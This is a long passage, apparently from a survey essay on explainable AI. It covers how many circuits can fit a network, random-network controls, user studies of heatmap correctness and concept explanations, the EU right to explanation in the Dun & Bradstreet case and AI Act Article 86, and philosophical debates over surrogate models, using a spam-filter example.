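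Someone who believed that A was the whole circuit might remove it to stop the filter from reacting to "money", but the filter would react as before. The paper cites evidence of a similar effect in language models, where other components can compensate when researchers remove one that seemed important.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched very small networks to see how common such ties are. They trained the networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and combine the results.

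In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swaps as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

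As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

These counts overstate the number of different accounts, because Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, from one to four.

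The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output, and adding the untouched earlier layers to any of them gives a circuit for the whole network. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so it is unclear how large the problem is there.

### What each check can rule out

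A random-network control can take the form of a significance test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test for probes on BERT, using 100 random versions. A probe for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing in every layer, but it did not do significantly better than probes on the random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because the word embeddings carry much of it and random layers preserve it. But a probe's success in those layers is not evidence that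 BERT's training put it there.

The control determines what the test can rule out. If researchers randomise the whole network, they test whether training made any difference. If they keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the later layers, they test whether those layers add anything. Neither control helps researchers choose between explanations of the trained network. For example, in the filter with two units, a circuit with only A and one with only B would both easily beat a random network.

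Uncertainty estimates, made by repeating an analysis with other samples, random seeds and settings, show how much the result depends on chance. But even if the result is stable, other explanations may fit too. For example, if A and B both fit, a search that always tries A first will return A every time. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which in this case would be "A, B or both".

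Richer interventions can then shorten that list, because an added intervention can rule out an explanation that fitted perfectly before but can never add one. With only two units, it was easy to see that switching one on would help, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival circuits in a language model. More interventions also help little if the set of explanations is too flexible, as it was with the lookup-table conversions.

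Another check is whether different methods agree. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, borrow this idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if methods with different weaknesses all lead to it. They first require each method to give consistent explanations across related applications, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Consistency isn't enough on its own either. Guided backpropagation's explanations remained consistent when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, although they should have changed.

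Agreement between methods can rule out errors peculiar to one method, but not errors they share. Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input both produced recognisable outlines for random networks. They agreed because both multiply by the input, so their agreement was not evidence about the network. All these checks are designed to catch unintentional errors, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

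### Does a network implement one algorithm?

A realist would object that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. After all, its weights are fixed after training, and anyone with access can read them. *Causal Abstraction* makes this view precise by defining when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a network, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to the network's internal workings.

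*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies, without rejecting realism, that realists need identifiability too, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

The filter with two units partly supports the realist, because there was a fact about how it worked and an intervention revealed it. But all the candidate explanations described the filter in terms of the same two units. In a large network, researchers also have to decide which combinations of activations count as variables. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that, without limits on this choice, a network implements practically every algorithm for its task. A realist therefore has to say which combinations are legitimate before claiming that the network implements only one algorithm.

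One can also stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The one-unit circuits in the spam filter are not equivalent in this way, because their predictions differ when someone switches A on.

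## What people learn from explanations

An explanation that matches a model more closely doesn't necessarily help people predict or control it better. Still, researchers mostly evaluate explanations by computer, measuring how closely they match the model, because experiments with users take time and money.

### Four outcomes of an explanation

Experiments with users mainly measure

- whether people can predict the model's output for a new input, which researchers call forward simulation;
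- whether people notice when the model is wrong;
- whether people accept the model's output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance;
- whether people feel that they understand the model.

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose the spam filter S labels 80 of 100 emails correctly, and Alice makes the final decision on each. Without explanations, she accepts 70 of the 80 correct labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She overrules the other 10 wrong labels, so she is right about 70 + 10 = 80 emails. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the correct labels and 18 of the wrong ones, so she is right about 78 + 2 = 80 emails. She now agrees with S on 96 emails instead of 80, but her decisions are no more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies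 in which explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right.

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two attributes or eight, and only some people could see its formula. Those who saw a formula with two attributes were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to deal with.

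Explanations may not help people notice a fault they don't already suspect. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on artefacts they had added to the pictures. They tested whether attributions, concept vectors and lists of influential training examples would reveal an artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods did poorly, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use. The copyright watermark on the horse photographs was easier to find because a heatmap could highlight it and anyone could recognise it.

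### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues directly tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct. They showed 200 people with university degrees line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line had 200 points that rose and fell at random, with a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added to one stretch of 30 points. The random variation produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

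A heatmap showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. In one group, the highlighted part covered exactly the right 30 points. In the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of them. They call this overlap "correctness" and treat it as a form of faithfulness. There was no real model, so they knew what determined each class.

Participants predicted which class the AI would assign to each of 20 graphs and learned the answer after each prediction. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

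| Overlap | Participants | Average score | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% interval) | Effect size (d) | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | | | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | −0.31 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 | 2 |

The effect size d is the difference divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at full overlap. The result at 85 per cent was inconclusive because the drop could be due to chance but could also be larger than 10 points.

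Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, partly because scores fell by only 1.9 points between 70 and 55 per cent. But scores at 70 per cent were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall. The average fell by 6.6 and then 8.1 points over the first two steps, which would also fit a steady decline that reaches chance at about 70 per cent.

Participants' scores were split in a way that the averages don't show. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right. Someone guessing would do that about 0.6 per cent of the time. Many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

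Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used a heatmap with 70 per cent overlap, since it still covered 21 of the 30 points. But participants had to discover the rule from 20 examples, and the heatmap in every example also highlighted an irrelevant part of the line.

Even a perfect heatmap showed participants only where to look, and they still had to work out that the shape of the line there determined the class. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the line itself. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much any of the heatmaps helped.

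### Feeling that one understands

Participants also rated how well they understood the AI. At full overlap, 59 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how it worked. The figure was 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's decisions.

Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements they rated. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero. A company that tested its explanations with a satisfaction survey would therefore learn little about whether customers understood them, and probably least if the explanations were inaccurate.

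Some people could also predict the AI without correctly describing what it did. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80 per cent with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Similarly, the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves chose more of them afterwards, but no one managed to state the concepts. Some of the nine people who named a wrong rule may have known what to look for but lacked the words. Short answers are also hard to classify, and the two researchers who coded them at first disagreed on 27 of 200.

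### Telling a generalisation from a mistake

To understand a concept explanation, people have to work out what its examples have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell a useful generalisation from an error. The 33 participants judged an AI that supposedly decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each of 60 photographs, they saw the AI's decision and five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. Müller had chosen all the decisions and snippets by hand.

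Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The table shows the five types of snippets, using a photograph of someone walking on the tracks as an example, and the average rating for each type across all photographs.

| Type | Snippets in the example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing different things on tracks | 54.8 |
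| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on tracks and elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

The type of snippet had a large effect on participants' ratings overall (partial η² = 0.74, where 1 would mean that it explained all the variation not due to other factors). Participants rated generalisations significantly lower than precise matches and about the same as wrong actions. Müller had expected them to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches, and higher than wrong actions, because a person on the tracks is in danger whether they are walking or standing.

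The p-value for the comparison between generalisations and wrong actions was above 0.9, which makes the two look more alike than the data can establish. Müller corrected for multiple comparisons by multiplying each p-value by ten, because five types make ten pairs. Still, the small difference between the two was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

One reason may be that the names participants gave the snippets usually mentioned where people were in relation to the tracks, but less often what they were doing. For generalisations, 94 per cent of the names mentioned position and 37 per cent mentioned actions. For wrong actions, the figures were 96 and 35 per cent. Many participants would have called both sets something like "person on tracks", which fits both an AI that ignores people's actions and one that mistakes walking for standing.

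This judgement may be reasonable. If both kinds of AI recognise that someone is on the tracks, the difference between them may not matter for deciding whether that person is in danger. It would matter if someone later used the same AI for a task that depended on people's actions. Participants penalised the AI when its snippets got the relation to the tracks wrong, so they noticed an error in the attribute that mattered most.

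Another explanation, according to Müller, is that participants thought a good set of snippets should be as uniform as possible. Their comments on variation within a set were mostly critical. Nobody had told them that an AI needs to generalise, and Müller suggests that telling them this might change the ratings.

### Why studies reach different results

Baer and colleagues review three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with an AI's help, Spitzer and colleagues used architectural styles, and Cabitza and colleagues used logic puzzles. In all three, wrong explanations made people do worse. Spitzer and colleagues found that people also did worse on their own afterwards.

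Studies that compared real attribution methods had less clear results. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between an explanation's computed scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Like Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs, but they found no clear link either. On some of their datasets, people predicted worse with the more correct explanations.

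One reason for the difference is that a deliberately false explanation differs from a true one far more than two established attribution methods usually differ in their scores. The methods' heatmaps also vary in detail and complexity, so a more correct heatmap may be harder to read.

The effect of a poor heatmap also depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues' participants often succeeded despite poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the objects without help. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment had no such knowledge to rely on, so an inaccurate heatmap did more harm.

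Knowledge of the subject can also help people catch an AI's mistakes if the explanation gives them something to check. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites earlier research which found that people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Explanations that were too complex or did not make the AI's uncertainty clear could mislead people when the AI was wrong.

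Finally, the measured benefit of explanations depends on what researchers compare them with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with an AI's predictions and explanations than without AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. A larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

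These averages are about people's final decisions, so explanations may still help people predict what a model will do. In the example above, Alice might learn to predict S's labels perfectly and still not know which were wrong.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Someone affected by an automated decision may need an explanation to contest it, whether or not explanations improve decisions on average. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

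The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, because it showed her to have very good credit. A court-appointed expert said the agency should disclose her data, the formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the agency had described its method accurately.

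The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It added that a company cannot meet this duty merely by providing a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

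An explanation must therefore be both true and intelligible. The agency's first explanation to CK was easy to read but apparently false, while the formula could be exactly right and still mean nothing to her. A surrogate that produced CK's correct score through a different calculation would also be a doubtful answer, because it would not describe the procedure the agency applied. Rao's result about explanations that are correct for every possible input does not make the duty impossible to meet, because the requirement to be concise allows a company to leave things out.

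The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to giving them a counterfactual. Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by running the system once with the changed data. But a company can choose which counterfactual to give. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have led to approval, a company that mentions only income is telling the truth but leaving out the postcode, which the applicant might most want to contest.

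Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

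Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which did not postpone Article 86 but did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. It is unclear from the amended timetable, reproduced on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, whether people can use the Article 86 right before then.

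*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines that make explanations meaningful and usable and link them to enforcement. Such guidelines would need separate checks for whether an explanation is true and whether people can understand it. When a company invokes trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The regulator or court could then compare the explanation with what the system does. To find out whether people can understand the explanation, it would have to test it on people like CK, for example by asking them which changes to their data would have led to a different decision.

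## Is an explanation only a simplified function?

The Court of Justice wants an explanation to describe the procedure a company actually applied. But according to Renftle and colleagues, almost every XAI method produces a simple function that only approximates a model. Some critics object to calling such a function an explanation, others think people can do without an explanation, and still others think XAI offers more than simplified functions.

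### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that nobody can explain a black box with complete accuracy. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation is a second model that should reproduce what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced the black box completely, people could use it instead and would not need the black box.
3. So if people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs.
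4. Anyone who cannot tell which inputs those are cannot trust the explanation.

In her example, an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, so the explanation is wrong 10 per cent of the time. She concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The third step is right about readable surrogates that cover a whole model, but an explanation need not be a copy of the model. The statement "S would have passed email M without the word 'money'" reproduces almost nothing of the spam filter S, yet it can be entirely true. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a network that returns the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the simpler function f(x) = x matches the network exactly. It gives the wrong output for −3, but that doesn't make an explanation false if it covers only positive inputs.

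The fourth step is too strong if the user has access to both models, because the user can then run both on M and see whether they agree. Finding out whether they agree for the same reason is harder, and Rudin considers this the more important problem.

### Right outputs, wrong attributes

Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history both correlate with race. A surrogate that attributes predicted arrests to a person being black could therefore match such a model's predictions fairly well, although the model never uses race.

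Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. She says COMPAS does not appear to be linear and may not use race.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose S's spam score is the square of the number of links in an email, and S ignores the sender's country. In the mail S receives, every domestic email has one link and every foreign email has either none or two. A researcher who fits a linear surrogate to the scores gets

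score = 2 × links + foreign − 1,

where "foreign" is 1 for a foreign sender and 0 otherwise. The surrogate gives 1 for domestic emails, and 0 or 4 for foreign ones, exactly as S does. It has perfect fidelity on all the mail that occurs, but it wrongly implies that S adds a point for a foreign sender. A straight line can't follow a square, and the sender's country happens to make up the difference.

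The researcher could discover the mistake by taking a domestic email with one link and changing its sender to a foreign one. The surrogate's score would rise from 1 to 2, while S would still return 1. Outsiders could not easily run such a test on COMPAS because its owner keeps the formula secret. The objection also concerns only which inputs COMPAS uses. If its errors harm one group more than another, they do so whether or not race is an input.

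An explanation can also fail without containing anything false. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because each shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

She suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The surrogate for S correctly summarizes the scores that S gives to real mail. The new name might prevent a false inference about the sender's country, but a user would still not know which attributes S uses.

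### Can people do without explanations?

Another critic, the philosopher Krishnan, argues that people need not insist that models be explainable, because they want explanations as a means to other goals and can reach those goals in other ways (summarised in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

One such goal is to have good grounds for believing a model's output. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a model's tested accuracy is enough to justify believing its output. Another goal is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that statistics about a model's outputs can reveal bias, and that developers can correct it without understanding the model.

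Suppose an auditor gives S 1,000 legitimate domestic emails and 1,000 legitimate foreign ones, and S flags 20 domestic and 100 foreign emails. This reveals a disparity without any explanation, so Krishnan is right about detection. But the figures don't show whether S uses the sender's country or something that varies with it, such as the number of links. If S ignores the country, removing it from the inputs would change nothing. To find out whether S uses the country, the auditor has to change it and run S again, which is what a counterfactual method does.

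London, another critic, compares opaque models with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that a doctor who cannot explain how a drug works can still explain the decision to prescribe it, for example by pointing to trials with similar patients. A model that recommends treatments does the doctor's job, so we should compare it with the doctor rather than the drug.

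Buijsman also argues that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, people who had to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a model that was 86 per cent accurate, while those without advice were right 55.5 per cent of the time. When the advised group disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with an 85 per cent accurate system than with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

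These results are a reason not to judge a model by its accuracy alone, but they do not show that explanations would help. On average, people working with AI have not made more accurate decisions when given explanations. Buijsman accepts that current explanations fall short, and proposes using AI only in ways that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the AI. The model could then remain opaque, so Buijsman concedes much of Krishnan's conclusion.

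Robbins, whose argument Buijsman also discusses, ties the need for an explanation to the decision rather than the model. People have to explain hitting someone, but not craving Chinese food. By the same standard, the moves of the Go program AlphaGo need no explanation because they harm no one.

Robbins describes a catch-22 for decisions that can cause harm. An explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, but that person could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

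Buijsman answers that people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write down complete rules. They can identify cats and judge whether someone drives well, but they can't define either skill precisely. Similarly, anyone can tell that the copyright watermark the image classifier relied on doesn't make an animal a horse, but knowing this doesn't help them write a program that recognises horses. Robbins's argument works better when the acceptable considerations form a short list, as they might for a loan. Even then, developers may need data to decide how much weight to give each one.

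### Does a model have reasons?

If a colleague had thrown away email M, Alice could ask for their reason. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that XAI cannot give her S's reason under either of the two main types of philosophical account.

Causal accounts tie a reason to states of a person that cause an action or dispose the person towards it. These states must also support a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could support such an attitude.

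On interpretative accounts, giving someone's reason for a decision means showing it in a positive light from that person's point of view. This assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Whoever gives the explanation must also be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed right. According to Graff, neither black-box models nor the methods that explain them meet these conditions.

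Suppose LIME gives the word "money" a coefficient of 0.4. A colleague who distrusted the word could add that fraudsters often ask for money. If Alice asks why S counts the word against an email, the only answer is that it was common in the training emails labelled "spam". That caused S's behaviour, but S did not take it into consideration. Graff therefore recommends treating XAI outputs as other types of explanation, such as causal ones. The objection is only to reading more into simplified functions, not to the functions themselves.

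Zerilli argues that to judge whether an automated decision is justified, it is often enough to describe the system as if it had beliefs and goals, provided the description matches its behaviour. Such a description is itself a simplification that people can test against what the system does.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also points out that people who give reasons often regulate their later behaviour to fit them. A loan officer who cites an applicant's debts is under some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, but a LIME explanation that highlights debts has no effect on the model's next output.

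### Does XAI answer only one question?

Renftle and colleagues set aside Alice's questions about the origins of S because XAI methods tend to leave out how developers made a model. But some methods do cover this, such as those Páez mentions in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that identify influential training examples. These estimate how a model's output would have changed without a particular example in the training data. Retraining the model without that example would give a more direct answer, but doing this for every example usually takes too much computation.

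Suppose spam filter S flags any email that contains "invoice" if more than half of the training emails with that word were spam. There were five such emails, and three were spam. If any one of those three had been missing from the training data, S would have let email M through. Other developers could have trained an identical filter on 500 such emails, 300 of them spam, and then removing any single email would have made no difference. The two filters are the same function, but they differ in which training emails mattered, so no simplified version of the function can show which ones did.

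This refutes the claim that XAI answers only one question, if the claim covers every method. Renftle and colleagues sometimes limit the claim to almost all methods. That weaker claim still holds, since most surrogates, attributions and concept methods take the trained model as given.

Questions of the form "why this rather than that?" are a weaker challenge. Suppose S sorts mail into spam, promotions and the inbox, and labels M as spam. S would put M in promotions if it did not contain "money", and in the inbox if it came from a known sender. So "Why is M spam and not a promotion?" has a different answer from "Why is M spam and not in the inbox?"

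Counterfactuals answer both questions. Renftle and colleagues treat counterfactuals as approximations near one input, but these answers give S's exact outputs for two altered emails. If we called them a function defined on three emails, any true statement about S's outputs would count as a simplified function, and the claim that an explanation is only a simplified function would be nearly uninformative. However, a good simple function for S would provide both answers, so the questions concern parts of that function and nothing beyond it.

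*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* goes further and treats the categories of explanation as irreducible to one another. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) helps explain the disagreement by separating the means XAI uses, such as local approximations, from the ends, which depend on what someone wants to explain and to whom. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* similarly distinguishes proximate from ultimate aims. Renftle and colleagues found that most XAI methods share a means, a simple function, but people can use the same function to answer different questions.

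Experiments on a model's internals raise a harder problem for this view, because they can distinguish models that give the same outputs. Suppose two filters both flag exactly the emails that contain "money" and come from an unknown sender. The first counts how many of these two signs an email has and flags it if the count is two. The second checks for the word and looks at the sender only if it finds the word. Any surrogate that predicts only labels fits both filters equally well. But if researchers set the count to two while the first filter processes a harmless email, that filter flags the email. They can't run the same experiment on the second filter because it has no count.

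Renftle and colleagues include a model's intermediate results among the technical attributes that need translation. If "model" means the whole sequence of steps, their question also covers these experiments, because a causal abstraction is a simpler sequence with named steps. But then a surrogate that matches only the final outputs does not fully answer their question.

### Explanations as idealised models

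Some philosophers reply to Rudin that scientific models are also false, often deliberately, and that people still learn from them. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R as a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. On this view, a surrogate is a model of a model, and its inaccuracies can be idealisations of the same kind.

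Defenders of this view give LIME as an example. Its linear function is simple enough to follow, and users can ignore any feature with a coefficient of zero. Because LIME focuses on small changes, it also highlights changes that a loan applicant might be able to make. If this helps people understand the model, then differences between LIME's function and the model do not by themselves rule out understanding.

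The reply refutes the general principle that an unfaithful model can't provide understanding. But an idealisation helps only if people know roughly what it leaves out and when that matters. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules, gives 0.997. If the same gas is compressed into 0.1 litres, the ideal gas law gives 246 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 70. Physicists know why the simpler law fails when molecules are crowded together.

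A developer can acquire similar knowledge about a surrogate. Developers can run the original model on almost any input, so they can measure the surrogate's errors directly, often more easily than scientists can test their models against nature. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes simplified models as useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a system will do and how it might fail. A loan applicant usually lacks this training and access, and sees only the explanation.

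Users may also be unable to tell an idealisation from a finding. LIME limits the number of words in its explanation, so a word may be missing because it has no effect on S or because its effect was too small to make the list. Physicists know that molecules take up space even though the ideal gas law assumes they don't, but Alice could easily conclude that a missing word has no effect. The omission would then mislead her even if nobody intended it to, and a company that chooses what to omit may well intend to mislead.

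The defence is also more convincing when an explanation leaves something out than when it invents a cause. Treating a curved relationship as a straight line is a recognisable simplification. But the extra point for foreign senders in the surrogate for S describes an influence that does not exist.

### Toy models of models

Páez compares very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists, with toy models in science. The comparison is limited because a toy model and a detailed model describe the same thing, such as a gas, while a surrogate describes another model. That model is usually built to capture useful correlations rather than causes.

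Páez argues that whether a surrogate represents a model depends on its users and their purposes, not on whether it resembles the model or shares its structure. On this account, people understand the model to the extent that they can use it, manipulate it and draw inferences about it. Experiments with users would then have to determine how large a decision tree can be before it stops being a toy model.

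It is hard to decide which uses count. The surrogate with the extra point would let Alice predict the score of every email she receives. If prediction is the test, she understands S. But she could not rely on the surrogate to control S. Suppose she runs a foreign newsletter with two links and wants to lower its score. The surrogate implies that switching to a domestic address would reduce the score from 4 to 3, but S would still return 4.

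Global surrogates are not clearly more stable than local explanations. Páez prefers them partly because tiny changes to an input can drastically change a local explanation, but concedes that decision trees are also very sensitive to small changes in their training data. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a single model also varied from run to run.

### Explanation and interpretation

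Erasmus and colleagues argue that even the most complex network has an explanation, because one can list all its weights and the values of an input, then deduce the output. Adding more weights makes the deduction longer and can make it harder for people to understand, but it is still a deduction.

On one account, interpretation is the process of turning an explanation into a more understandable one, for example by approximating the original or covering fewer cases. A surrogate is then the result of interpreting the full explanation, and a LIME explanation is both approximate and local.

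In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes the output, whether or not anyone knows it. It is false if an explanation must be a true description that people can give, because nobody can connect the weights to the input's attributes or verify the values in the hidden layers. Páez also objects that scientific laws are general, while a list of weights describes a single artefact.

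The point about verification is weak because anyone with access to the finished model can read its weights, even though the training data may not determine which of the many sets that could have performed equally well a developer ends up with. The objection about generality is stronger, although a network's formula does apply to inputs nobody has tried yet.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their thesis does little to help Alice. A list of a trillion weights would count as an explanation, but she would still need a simpler version in words she knows. Approximation and translation would remain as problems of interpretation. Páez, who thinks surrogates are not true enough to count as scientific explanations, proposes the name "understandable AI" instead. Both sides accept that people need something simpler than the full model, but disagree about what to call it.

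### What each side must grant

The researcher can correct the surrogate for S by adding altered emails to the data, so that domestic and foreign emails have zero, one and two links equally often. The best linear fit is then

score = 2 × links − ⅓,

and the sender's country has a coefficient of zero.

| Email | Score from S | Original surrogate | Corrected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, one link | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
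| Foreign, no links | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Foreign, two links | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Domestic, no links (altered) | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Domestic, two links (altered) | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Foreign, one link (altered) | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

The corrected surrogate gets every score slightly wrong, including those for real mail, but it correctly represents S as using the number of links and ignoring the sender's country. Rudin would therefore have to grant that errors in a surrogate's outputs do not always make it a worse guide to the model. Defenders of idealisation would have to accept that the original surrogate was misleading despite its perfect fidelity, and that no one could tell this from its formula. They would also need to tell users where the corrected surrogate stops being a good approximation, since for an email with ten links S returns 100 and the surrogate returns 19.67.

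Krishnan can say that Alice needs neither surrogate if she only wants a filter that makes few mistakes. But she cannot learn from S's accuracy whether S penalises foreign senders. Neither surrogate gives S's reasons in Graff's sense, so Graff's objection doesn't help us choose between them. Erasmus and colleagues could count both as approximate interpretations, but would need a further standard to prefer one.

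One obvious test of a surrogate is whether it correctly predicts what the model does when someone changes the input. The original surrogate failed this test when the researcher changed the sender's country. More generally, developers could publish each explanation with predictions that would disprove it if they turned out to be false. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they used a circuit to predict that their model would misjudge long nested lists.

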